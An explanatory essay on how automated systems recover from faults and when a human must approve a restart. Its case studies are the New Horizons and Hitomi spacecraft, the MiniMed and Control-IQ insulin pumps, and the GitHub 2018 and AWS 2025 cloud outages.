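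New Horizons has a nuclear power source instead of solar panels, so its safe modes mainly protect the radio link. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz et al., 2007) describes two of these modes. In the first, the craft points its main antenna at Earth and sends data at 10 bits per second. If it can't make contact, perhaps because its star trackers have failed, it points at the Sun instead, since Earth always appears close to the Sun from Pluto's distance, and sends a tone that signals a critical fault.

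The on-board software triggers these modes by checking sensor data against rules (126 at launch). A rule acts only after a reading has stayed outside its limits for a set time, so that noise or a planned turn doesn't stop the mission. This wait is like a dwell time, except that it delays the stop instead of the return.

During a long cruise, a spacecraft can usually afford to wait for instructions from the ground. New Horizons took more than nine years to reach Pluto, and a few days in safe mode on the way did little harm. A wrong automatic action could waste propellant or permanently turn the antenna away from Earth, and nobody can go out to repair the spacecraft. In the decision model, *D* is small and *H* is the whole mission. *r* can also be high because engineers, unlike a pilot in an emergency, have time to test a remedy on a simulator before they send it.

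Operators still work this way. In November 2026, NASA (2026) announced that its teams were investigating separate faults on the Mars Odyssey orbiter and the Perseverance rover. Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026) reports that Odyssey's instruments were off while engineers tested a reaction wheel that had stopped spinning. When a reaction wheel speeds up in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other without using propellant.

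### Hitomi: a rotation that existed only in the software

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi on 17 February 2016 into an orbit 575 km above Earth. The telescope cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*, and lasted less than six weeks. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from the satellite's data and simulations. Times below are in Japan Standard Time.

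| Time on 26 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:13 | Contact with the main ground station ends during a planned turn towards a new target |
| 03:22 | The turn ends |
| About 04:10 | The star tracker finds stars and then loses them; a false rotation estimate stays in the software |
| About 04:14 | The star tracker is working again, but the software rejects its readings |
| 05:49–10:04 | The satellite passes over stations in Spain and Australia three times, pointing the wrong way |
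| 10:06–10:10 (estimated) | The reaction wheels reach their limit and the thrusters take over |
| About 10:37 (estimated) | The satellite breaks up |

Hitomi's gyroscopes measured how fast the spacecraft was turning, and its software added up the measurements to work out where the spacecraft was pointing. Gyroscopes have a small steady error, called bias, which makes the calculated direction increasingly wrong over time. The software used the star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns, to estimate this bias and subtract it.

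Let *ω* be the satellite's true rate of rotation, *b* the true bias and *B* the software's estimate of the bias. The gyroscopes read *ω* + *b*, so the software calculates a rate of *ω* + *b* − *B*. To keep the telescope still, the control system holds the calculated rate at zero, which makes the true rate

*ω* = *B* − *b*.

The satellite stays still if the estimate is right, but on 26 March the estimate was about 21.7 degrees per hour too high. The software therefore calculated that the motionless satellite was turning, and the reaction wheels compensated by turning it at the same rate in the opposite direction.

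The high estimate came from a setting meant to save observing time. After each turn, the software restarted its estimate and gave the first star readings a lot of weight. This made the estimate jump, but further readings normally brought it back down quickly. This time the star tracker lost the stars just after the jump, probably because too few bright stars were in view.

Hitomi's star tracker gave correct readings once it recovered, but the software ignored any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree. The error in that estimate grew at 21.7 degrees per hour, so it passed 1 degree in under three minutes. This was the reverse of the failure on Air France 447, where wrong airspeeds passed a check because they agreed with each other.

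The designers chose the 1-degree rule because star trackers sometimes give bad readings and gyroscopes are accurate over short periods. They expected people on the ground to deal with any longer disagreement between the two. But the rule had no time limit, so the software could go on rejecting correct star tracker readings for hours.

### Why the other safeguards failed

Hitomi should have entered a safe mode when its solar panels turned away from the Sun. Its Sun sensor measured accurately only within 20 degrees, but the satellite could point up to 30 degrees off during normal observations. To avoid unnecessary safe modes, the designers had the software instead calculate the Sun's direction from its estimate of where the satellite was pointing. By the last pass over Australia, the side that should have faced the Sun was about 123 degrees away from it, but the calculation did not show this.

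The same estimate disabled the system that slowed the reaction wheels. This system used electromagnets to push against Earth's magnetic field, but they could only push the right way if the software knew the satellite's orientation. The wheels' angular momentum kept rising and reached 112 newton-metre-seconds, near the limit of 120. When it hit the limit, the software switched to the last fallback, a safe mode that used thrusters.

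| Safeguard | What it relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Star tracker correction | A reading within 1 degree of the calculated orientation | The software rejected correct readings |
| Sun-angle check | The calculated orientation | No safe mode |
| Electromagnets | The calculated orientation | The wheels reached their limit |
| Thruster safe mode | Backup equipment, the Sun sensor and new thruster settings | The thrusters spun the satellite faster |

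The thruster mode did not depend on the false estimate. It switched to backup gyroscopes and a backup computer, and used the real Sun sensor to search for the Sun. It might have saved the satellite if its thruster settings had been right.

### Thruster settings that nobody tested

In late February, Hitomi extended a boom carrying some of its instruments. This changed how the spacecraft's mass was distributed, so the thrusters needed new settings. The plans written before launch did not include updating them. On 25 February an operator at a support company calculated the settings with two software tools meant for developers. The first tool produced some negative numbers, which the operator should have entered into the second as positive ones. The operator had used both tools before but was doing this task for the first time, without a manual.

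In JAXA's simplified example of the effect, the software calls for a turn in the negative direction, which requires thrusters 2 and 4. To save fuel, it subtracts the shortest firing time from the firing times of all four thrusters.

| | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct firing times | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Times with the wrong signs | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
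| After subtracting the shortest (−100) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Thrusters 1 and 3 turn the satellite in the positive direction. If it was already spinning that way, every command to slow it down would speed it up. Commands for a positive turn still worked, so testing only those would not have revealed the fault.

The company had a simulator for checking new settings. One operator asked another to run it, but only in conversation and without explaining that the new settings needed checking. Nobody checked them, and JAXA ordered the upload on 28 February without confirming that anyone had. When JAXA later simulated the wrong settings, the simulated satellite spun out of control, so the same test in February would probably have caught the error. The settings stayed on board for 27 days, apparently without effect because the wheels did the routine turning. Errors like this are especially likely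 to stay hidden in a fallback because it so rarely runs.

When the thrusters took over, Hitomi was turning about once every 16 hours. JAXA calculates that the boom would fail at 90 to 125 degrees per second, depending on the axis, and the solar panels at 150 degrees per second, or one turn every 2.4 seconds. The thrusters apparently spun the spacecraft up to that rate in about half an hour. Both panels probably broke off at the base.

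### What people on the ground could have seen

Hitomi was in contact with the ground for part of the morning. Data received at 05:49, more than four hours before the thrusters fired, showed the wrong orientation and low power. But since 17 March, JAXA had used the overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the other data during those passes. The main station's next contact was at 16:40.

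The star tracker had already behaved unexpectedly 19 times since launch, and engineers planned to adjust its settings after 26 March. Operators still kept scheduling turns that ended while the spacecraft was out of contact with the ground, and they sent JAXA's safety staff no substantive report of the problem.

JAXA describes a design in which a Sun sensor with a wider view would have triggered a gentler safe mode first. The satellite would have switched to its backup computer, which would have cleared the false estimate and let the electromagnets slow the wheels. It would not have needed its thrusters that day, but the wrong settings would have stayed on board until the next emergency. JAXA's lessons therefore cover both the estimate and the settings. Software should not reject star readings for long periods, an independent measurement such as the Sun sensor or the power supply should be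 able to trigger safe mode, and operators should test new settings on a simulator before sending them.

JAXA found that the project had detailed requirements for good observing conditions but few for safety. In the decision model's terms, the designers gave too much weight to *D*, the observing time lost to an unnecessary safe mode.

Spacecraft can still fail before they reach safe mode. In February 2026, one of the two satellites in Europe's Proba-3 mission had a fault that made it gradually lose its orientation and prevented it from entering safe mode, according to a European Space Agency statement quoted in NDTV's *Europe's Sun-Observation Satellite Loses Contact With Ground Control*. The satellite's solar panels turned away from the Sun, its battery drained and it lost contact with the ground.

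### New Horizons: a safe mode ten days before Pluto

On 4 July 2015, New Horizons was ten days from Pluto, and a command took about four and a half hours to reach it. According to Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, operators lost contact at 1:54 p.m. US Eastern time and regained it at 3:11 p.m. The main computer had overloaded while compressing data and storing the command sequence for the flyby at the same time. The backup computer took over, and the craft entered safe mode.

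A timing flaw in the commands people had sent caused the overload, and NASA found no hardware or software fault. Automatically repeating both jobs could therefore have caused the same overload.

The flyby sequence was due to start on 7 July, which left time for four round trips of commands and replies. The team planned to use three and keep one in reserve. It finished the recovery at about 9:30 a.m. on 6 July, nearly 44 hours after losing contact, and the sequence started on time. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the flyby, none of them essential. Mission leaders had chosen to give up the remaining observations before 7 July so that the team could concentrate on the recovery. The craft could not have made this judgement about scientific priorities by following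 its fault rules.

A 44-hour wait during the flyby would have been disastrous because the most important observations fell in the 24 hours around closest approach, and New Horizons could not turn back for a second attempt. It also couldn't contact Earth while pointing its instruments at Pluto, so for nearly 22 hours operators would not have known about a fault.

### Different rules for the flyby

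The engineers had planned for this before launch. Fountain and colleagues' 2007 paper describes a separate "encounter" state in which the craft tries to correct a critical fault and carry on. Rogers and Flanigan confirm in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* that the software would suspend the command sequence and wait for people during the cruise, but would keep the sequence running during the encounter and save as many observations as possible.

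| Phase | Response to a critical fault | What waiting would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise and approach | Enter safe mode until people command a return | A few days of less important observations |
| Encounter, from 7 days before closest approach to 2 days after | Correct the fault and continue the sequence | Possibly the main purpose of the mission |
| After the encounter | Enter safe mode again | A delay in sending data home |

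Safe mode made sense again after the flyby because a wrong action could have lost data that a few days' wait would only have delayed. About 99% of the flyby data was still on board, and New Horizons did not finish sending it until October 2016.

Under the decision model, a human gate could not be worthwhile during the flyby. If waiting loses the flyby, *D* is about as large as *H*, and *rq* cannot exceed 1. New Horizons had some value beyond Pluto, since it flew past another distant object, Arrokoth, in 2019. But even if that doubled *H*, waiting would be worthwhile only if people prevented a disaster in more than half of all restarts.

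The restart was fairly simple. Both computers held the flyby sequence in permanent memory, and each command ran at a set time on the spacecraft's clock. After a reboot, the spacecraft would rejoin the sequence in about seven minutes. The team had planned each essential observation at least twice, far enough apart that one reboot could not spoil both attempts.

The engineers also limited when the craft could restore itself:

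- **Start:** They expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault, and most essential observations began three days before closest approach. They therefore started the encounter seven days before it, so that they could still fix a fault that occurred just beforehand.
- **End:** Hersman, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *The New Horizons Spacecraft*, explain that if the command to leave encounter mode failed, a timer would end it and put the craft into safe mode.
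- **Known causes:** The team scheduled no more writing to permanent memory during the encounter, which ruled out a repeat of the 4 July overload.

People therefore approved every restart in advance, as an engineer does by turning on a motor drive's automatic restart, but they prepared far more thoroughly. Johns Hopkins APL (2020), the laboratory that operates New Horizons, reports that its engineers identified 249 possible abnormal conditions for the nine days and prepared a response to each. They also rehearsed on the spacecraft itself, running the 22 hours around closest approach in 2012 and most of the full sequence in 2013. Both rehearsals left out observations that might have pointed the instruments too close to the Sun.

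Bowman mentions no fault during the encounter that would have required a restart, so the flyby's success does not show that the restart would have worked. The restart had, however, been tested much more thoroughly than Hitomi's thruster settings.

### Choosing the rule for each phase

There can be even less time to respond during a launch. Johnson, Dorney and colleagues (2021) explain that NASA's Space Launch System rocket needs on-board fault management because failures in its engines or steering spread very quickly. Even a controller in constant contact with the rocket could not respond in time.

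NASA's *HR-37*, a page of its current software engineering handbook, tells designers to set time limits for detecting, isolating and recovering from faults according to the mission phase. For life-critical functions on crewed spacecraft, a fault needs to be isolated in under a second, while the limits for deep-space missions may have to allow for communication delays. The guidance covers both automatic recovery, such as a reboot or a switch to backup equipment, and recovery commanded by an operator. It adds that when recovery is impossible, isolating the fault must be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

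NASA also recommends testing recovery with deliberately introduced faults and under the worst conditions, such as low power or long communication delays. It calls for strict control over changes to fault-handling software. Hitomi's error was in a table of numbers, not in the program, so such controls need to cover code and settings, including settings that operators change after launch.

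## Insulin pumps: the cost of asking the user to restart automation

Restarting automation can be a burden even for someone who is wearing the device, as insulin pump users are. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system of its kind, often required a finger prick before automatic control would resume. In four clinics, between 14% and 49% of the people who started on it gave up the automatic mode. Later systems stop less often and keep more of their users, though easier restarting probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

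### How automatic delivery works and when it stops

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must supply it themselves. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes and kidneys over years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to seizures or coma within hours. The usual target is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the share of the day a person spends within it is their *time in range*. Studies also report HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

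A pump supplies a steady background flow of insulin, called *basal* insulin, and larger single doses, called *boluses*, for a meal or a high glucose reading. In the 670G's Auto Mode, a sensor under the skin measures glucose and an algorithm adjusts the basal flow every five minutes. The user still has to enter meals and confirm corrections, so engineers call the system a hybrid closed loop.

Auto Mode can stop in two stages. If readings are missing or doubtful, or the algorithm has been at its delivery limit for too long, the pump switches to a fixed, cautious insulin rate called Safe Basal for up to 90 minutes. If the user has not provided the requested fingerstick reading or calibration by then, the pump switches to Manual Mode and follows a preset programme. It can also switch directly to Manual Mode if glucose stays high for too long. Waiting in Manual Mode is tolerable but not fully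 safe, because the programme does not respond when glucose rises or falls.

To return to Auto Mode, the user pricks a finger, measures blood glucose with a meter and enters the result. Medtronic also requires a calibration at least every 12 hours (*About Auto Mode*) and describes four a day as optimal (*Before using Auto Mode*). After calibrating a new sensor, the user must wait 30 minutes before entering the reading that starts Auto Mode.

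### How many people gave up

Restarts were frequent. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, a study of children and adolescents new to the 670G, reported 8.4 exits from Auto Mode per week in the first two weeks and 4.2 per week by the third month. Participants also calibrated the sensor three or four times a day.

Three peer-reviewed studies followed people who started the 670G in ordinary clinical care. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) tracked children and young adults in Colorado. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed children and adults at Stanford. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) looked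 back at the records of children in Perth.

| Clinic | People | How use changed | Gave up Auto Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 92, aged 2–25 | Time in Auto Mode fell from 65.5% in month 1 to 51.2% in month 6 | 30% by 6 months |
| Stanford | 79, aged 9–61 | At least 28% had stopped by month 3 | 33% at 12 months |
| Perth | 71, average age 12 | Time in Auto Mode fell from 78% at 4 weeks to 63% at 6 months | 14% over the whole study |

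The later Colorado figure was worse. Berget reports in a conference abstract that 49% of 93 young people, probably largely the same group, had stopped within a year. The Boston figures are less clear. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that 19% of 83 patients stopped. Medicine Matters gives 38% for the same researcher's work, over a "variable period of time", compared with 5% in the trial that led to the system's approval for that age group.

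Users mostly blamed the work of keeping the system running. At Stanford, 16 of the 26 people who had stopped by the end of the year cited sensor problems, and only three cited fear of hypoglycaemia. Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020), in *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*, asked the 28 Colorado patients who had stopped for their reasons, which included calibrations, alarms and the time the system took. In Perth, 12 of 38 families listed frequent exits among the features they liked least, and 10 listed alarms that disturbed sleep.

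The studies support the conclusion that people gave up because of the total number of interruptions, including restarts. The answers don't show how much restarts alone contributed, because users have to calibrate the sensor even when Auto Mode never stops, and a sensor that fails early is a nuisance under any restart rule.

Some groups coped well. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports that carefully selected and trained participants spent 85.6% of the time in Auto Mode after a year, and none dropped out. Use also varied by age in a US study of 276 users reported by *the limbic*. People aged 26 to 49 used automatic control 79% of the time and those over 60 used it 85% of the time, and both groups kept this up for a year. Use among people under 26 started lower and declined.

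In the decision model, the waiting cost *D* covers a single delay. For a pump, each delay also carries a small chance that the user will never restart automation. A designer who looked at any one finger prick would see almost no harm, but the chance accumulates over repeated exits. If one exit in 300 makes a user give up, then at 4.2 exits a week, or about 109 in six months, the chance of still using Auto Mode at the end is (299/300)¹⁰⁹, or about 70%. That happens to match the Colorado figure, although the real causes were more mixed.

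Patients who give up on automation can also lose other protection. According to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020), 21 of the 28 Colorado patients who stopped also gave up the sensor, so they lost any warning of low glucose. Like factory workers who disable a machine guard after too many nuisance stops, they ended up with less protection than a more lenient design might have given them. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, a 2022 review, reports that people with higher HbA1c tended to use the algorithm less, although they had more to gain from it. The Perth study found no such difference, but only ten of its patients stopped.

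### What changed in the 780G

Medtronic designed its next system, the MiniMed 780G, to leave automatic mode less often. It also gives automatic correction boluses as often as every five minutes, and can give larger ones when it detects a meal. Users can choose a glucose target of 100 mg/dL, whereas the 670G's target was 120.

Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, tested this algorithm on 157 people for three months. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode and had 1.2 exits a week. The most common causes of exits were users switching automatic mode off (0.3 a week), missed calibrations (0.3) and expired sensors (0.2). The study used the 670G's own pump and sensor, so better hardware cannot explain the result.

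Comparing the trial with the 670G clinics exaggerates the improvement. The trial had no control group, and its participants had used pumps for more than six months and agreed to at least four fingersticks a day. Over half had already used a hybrid closed loop. The 670G had also done well in its own trials, where the median adult spent 88% of the time in Auto Mode and the median adolescent 75.8%.

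*A Comparison of Two Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues, 2021) describes a fairer comparison, the FLAIR trial, in which 113 people used each system for 12 weeks, in random order. The figures below come from Carlson and colleagues' summary and from Healio's *Next-generation artificial pancreas user-friendly option for teens with type 1 diabetes* (2020).

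| | Before the trial | 670G | 780G algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in automatic mode | – | 75% | 86% |
| Time in range | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| HbA1c | 7.9% | 7.6% | 7.4% |

### How much credit the restart rules deserve

FLAIR allows a rough estimate of how much of the glucose improvement came from more time in automatic mode. Suppose time in range stayed at the earlier 57% whenever the 670G was in Manual Mode. To average 63% overall with three-quarters of the time in Auto Mode, users must have averaged 65% while it was on. If the 780G had matched that 65% and only raised automatic mode to 86% of the time, the overall average would have been about 64%. On this estimate, extra time in automatic mode accounts for about one of the four points gained, and better control during automatic mode accounts for the other three. This underestimates the contribution of extra time if the 670G tended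 to drop out when automation would have helped most, as it may have done when glucose stayed high.

Even that one point came mostly from fewer exits from automatic mode. Carlson and colleagues do not report an easier way to return to it. The automatic corrections may have prevented exits by lowering glucose before it had been high for too long. They made up 22% of all bolus insulin in Carlson and colleagues' trial and 66% of the bolus insulin delivered between midnight and 6 a.m., when most users were presumably asleep and could not have confirmed a dose. Bergenstal told Healio that the importance of the automatic corrections surprised him most.

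Abandonment rates may support a different conclusion from glucose results. The best evidence on abandonment comes from Tandem's Control-IQ, a competitor to the 670G that resumes by itself when sensor readings return and whose sensor needs no routine calibration. *Real-World Use of a New Hybrid Closed Loop Improves Glycemic Control* (Messer, Berget and colleagues, 2021) followed 191 young people who started Control-IQ at a large children's clinic. After six months, they were using automatic control 86.4% of the time, and fewer than 4% had stopped. The corresponding figures for the 670G, from earlier work by much the same team, were 51.2% and 30%.

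Removing human steps is the most plausible reason for that very large difference, given the complaints of people who quit the 670G. But Control-IQ removed the calibrations and the restart step and added automatic corrections all at once, so nobody can say how many users stayed because of each change.

Results for other current systems are similar. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System* tested the 780G with a newer disposable sensor and found that users spent over 93% of the time in automation. Time in range rose from 54.4% to 71.4% in young people and from 66.5% to 80.2% in adults. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, a 2026 study of a pump worn directly on the skin, four of 80 children stopped using the system within six months. *Real-World Evidence Analysis of a Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Alwan, Wilinska and colleagues,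 2023) reports a median of 94.7% of time in automation for 1,805 users of CamAPS FX, but it counted only people who used the closed loop at least 30% of the time. That rule excludes most people who gave up, so the figure doesn't show how many users abandon the system.

### The case for the finger prick

A fingerstick is an independent measurement, unlike an A330 pilot's check of the airspeed displays. A pump user with a blood meter can discover that the sensor is wrong, so *r* can be high even if the user is tired or knows little about the algorithm.

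Users had some reason to check the 670G's sensor readings. Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, found that 85.2% of readings were within 20% of a blood reference, or within 20 mg/dL at low glucose, so about one in seven fell outside that range. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* notes that the sensor's label required a confirming fingerstick before users dosed from a reading. The painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) could also interfere with the readings.

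Whether a sensor error is dangerous depends on its size. Suppose a user's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin, their true level is 150, and their target is 120. The right correction is 0.6 units. A sensor that reads 20% too high shows 180 and leads to a dose of 1.2 units, which lowers the user's glucose to 90, still in range. A sensor that reads 50% too high shows 225 and leads to a dose of 2.1 units, which lowers it to 45, a dangerous level.

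A system that resumes by itself can reduce this danger by limiting each dose. Control-IQ gives at most one automatic correction an hour, and only 60% of the calculated amount. In the example, that would be about 1.3 units, leaving the user's glucose at 87. Once the dose had taken full effect, the same faulty sensor would read about 130, close enough to the target to need little further correction. The limit slows the correction of true highs, but it reduces the danger without waking anyone.

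Limiting the dose does not help when insulin isn't reaching the body. If the pump's tube is blocked, glucose stays high whatever dose the algorithm sets, until someone finds the blockage and replaces the tube. In the one-year study with no dropouts, four of the six high-glucose episodes that needed medical advice came from blocked infusions. Blockages are a good reason to alert the user after a long high, as the 670G did, but a weaker reason to turn off automation until the user responds, since the preset programme sends insulin down the same tube.

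There is little direct evidence of harm from automatic restarts. Carlson and colleagues recorded no severe hypoglycaemia in 14,134 days with the 780G algorithm, but that is only about 39 years of use in total. The result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8 cases per 100 users a year, and the trial excluded people with recent severe episodes. FLAIR had one severe episode with the same algorithm. A recall of the 670G that began in 2019 concerned a ring that holds the insulin cartridge in place, so it isn't evidence about when automation should resume.

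The 780G still relies on the user to catch a bad sensor. In automatic mode it calculates boluses from sensor readings, and Medtronic's *MiniMed™ 770G system discontinuation* warns users to check with a meter if their symptoms do not match the reading. Users are now asked for a finger prick when there is evidence against the sensor, which should mean far fewer finger pricks. But they have to notice symptoms, which is difficult during sleep, and stay suspicious of a system that is nearly always right.

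## Cloud computing: automatic failover and repair

An insulin pump needs a person's help a few times a week, but in a large data centre something can break every few minutes. Operators leave most repairs to software, and customers seldom notice them. When the software acts on wrong information about the system, or on many machines at once, it can turn a small fault into a long outage. At GitHub in 2018, a 43-second network break triggered an automatic switch of databases from one US coast to the other, and service took about 24 hours to return to normal. At Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2025, one automated system deleted an address that it could not restore, and another later took working equipment out of service.

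### How software repairs a data centre

Software monitors each machine with *health checks*, such as asking a server for a reply every few seconds. If a machine keeps failing, the software may restart it, which clears many transient faults. It may also stop sending the machine work, or move the work to a standby machine, a step called *failover*. Self-restoration occurs when the original machine later passes its checks and takes its work back without human help.

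Faults occur too often for people to handle them one by one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports more than 44,000 failures in three months in the Chinese company's AI training clusters, or about 20 an hour. If each took someone 15 minutes, five people would have to be working at all times. Training is especially sensitive to faults because thousands of processors work in step, so one broken part can stop them all. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from an infrastructure company, notes that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training one of its Llama 3 models, or about one every three hours.

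*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a dissertation on Facebook's data centres, reports how often automatic repairs succeeded in the company's network in April 2018.

| Device | Failures that software fixed | Average wait for repair | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switch, which connects the servers in a rack | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.9 seconds |
| Fabric switch, which connects racks | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.5 seconds |
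| Core device, which connects data centres | 75% | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |

Half of the repairs consisted of turning a port off and on again. If such steps failed, the software opened a ticket for a person. Repairs succeeded less often on core devices because many ran other companies' software, which did not work with the repair program. The success rates may be slightly overstated, since in about 8.5% of repairs the software only collected details and alerted a technician.

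Repairs to rack and fabric switches waited for days, presumably because other switches could carry the traffic. A person would have had time to approve each repair, so the reason to automate them is the number of faults, not the need for speed. Someone who approved port restarts all day would also soon stop checking them.

Recovery is harder when the machines depend on each other. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a large AI model, lists 99 failures in one stage. Software resolved 89 of them. People had to step in twice after automatic recovery failed, seven other recovery attempts were interrupted, and one case is unclear from the records. In an earlier stage on 6,144 processors, the run restarted 103 times in about three weeks and typically took about an hour to return to full speed.

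Restarting does little good when the fault is persistent. Lablup followed 12 series of automatic restarts, 73 attempts in all, on a cluster of 504 processors, and only four series succeeded. Manual restarts succeeded even less often (12.5%) and had a median downtime of 3.3 hours, compared with 1.9 for automatic restarts, though people may have faced harder faults. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of training, so it helps to keep track of which machines have failed before. Beam's engineers use a two-strike rule to find machines that repeatedly fail the same check.

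AI agents now do some of this work. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that one system resolved over 90% of well-understood network failures without human intervention.

### GitHub's 43-second break

GitHub hosts software projects and keeps information about them in groups of databases. In each group, one *primary* database accepts changes and copies them to *replicas*, which handle most of the reading. In 2018 a program called Orchestrator could make a replica the new primary if the old one failed. Copies of Orchestrator ran in several places, and a majority had to agree before it acted.

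GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reports that maintenance work cut the link between its East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre. The Orchestrator copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach each other, so they formed a majority and promoted databases on the West Coast. When the link came back after 43 seconds, GitHub's applications began sending changes to the new primaries.

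The old primaries had accepted a few seconds of changes that they had not yet copied west. One of the busiest groups had only 954 such changes. But the servers on each coast now had changes that the other coast lacked, and merging them automatically was unsafe. For example, if one user renamed a project in the east just before the switch and a colleague renamed it differently in the west just after, software could not determine which name to keep.

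| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October, 22:52 | The link fails for 43 seconds and Orchestrator promotes the West Coast databases |
| 23:02 | Engineers find that many database groups are in an unexpected arrangement |
| 23:19 | They pause some services to protect users' data |
| 22 October, 00:05 | They begin planning to restore the East Coast databases from backups |
| 06:51 | Several groups are back, and GitHub predicts two more hours |
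| 11:12 | All primaries are on the East Coast again, but dozens of replicas are hours behind |
| 16:24 | The replicas have caught up and the original arrangement returns |
| 23:03 | GitHub finishes the backlog of delayed work |

By the time engineers were considering how to switch back, the West Coast databases held more than 30 minutes of new changes. The engineers chose to keep that data, even though it meant a longer outage. Meanwhile, most database calls from East Coast applications had to cross the country. If a crossing takes 60 milliseconds and a page needs 50 calls one after another, the page takes three seconds longer to load.

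GitHub tested its backup restoration every day, but had never needed to rebuild a whole group from backup. Copying and loading terabytes of data took hours. The two-hour prediction, based on the replicas catching up at a steady rate, was wrong because they slowed down as people in Europe and America started work. By the end, more than five million notifications to other services were waiting. The software dropped about 200,000 of them for passing an internal time limit before engineers extended the limit.

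Orchestrator had acted as configured. It could have been set to wait longer before promoting a database in another region. One more minute would have avoided 1,451 minutes of degraded service, but the same setting would add a minute of outage whenever a break outlasted the wait. If all minutes count equally, the longer wait is worthwhile when more than about one break in 1,450 ends during the added minute. If a minute of outage is ten times as bad as a minute of degraded service, that threshold rises to only about one in 145.

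GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from promoting databases across regions. Orchestrator can still promote them within a region, where the applications work much as before. But if the whole East Coast data centre failed, people would have to decide whether to switch to another region, and in 2018 they needed ten minutes just to see what had happened. GitHub was also working on serving users from several data centres at once, which would make it less dependent on such decisions.

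### AWS and the record that automation could not repair

AWS rents out computing services to other companies. Many of its own services depend on DynamoDB, a database service, and they find it through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. Software keeps DynamoDB's address records up to date as the available equipment changes. A program called the Planner writes lists of addresses, or plans, and three independent programs called Enactors apply them. AWS used three so that updates would continue if one failed.

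AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two Enactors, here called A and B, interfered with each other in its Northern Virginia region:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B applied the latest one.
3. Enactor A, relying on its old check, overwrote the latest plan with its outdated one.
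4. Enactor B cleaned up old plans and deleted the outdated one, which was now in use.

This left DynamoDB's main address record empty and the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the error it had caused. The equipment was still in place, but programs could not find it to make new connections.

| Time (US Pacific) | Event |
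|---|---|
| 19 October, 11:48 p.m. | The address record becomes empty |
| 20 October, 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 2:25 a.m. | They finish restoring the address records by hand |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming work and start rebooting parts of an overloaded server manager |
| 5:28 a.m. | The server manager has recovered, but a backlog of network settings builds up |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects trouble with health checks |
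| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | New virtual servers start normally again |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

The main outage ended at 2:20 p.m., so about 12 of its 14.5 hours came after the engineers had repaired the original fault. Part of the delay came from EC2, which rents out virtual servers. Its server manager holds a lease, a kind of temporary registration, for each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. Renewal needs DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for over two and a half hours. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, which created more attempts. AWS had no established procedure for this, and the engineers tried several fixes before limiting the load and restarting the manager's computers.

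New virtual servers then went into service before their network settings had reached them. Health checks on load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, alternately failed and passed even though the equipment behind them was healthy, so the system repeatedly removed equipment from service and returned it. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity.

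A dwell time before return, like the five minutes that solar inverters wait, would have stopped this switching back and forth, but it would also have kept healthy equipment out of service for longer. In this case, the system needed a limit on removals instead. Turning off automatic failover brought all the healthy capacity back, although for the next four and a half hours a person would have had to act if a zone had really failed.

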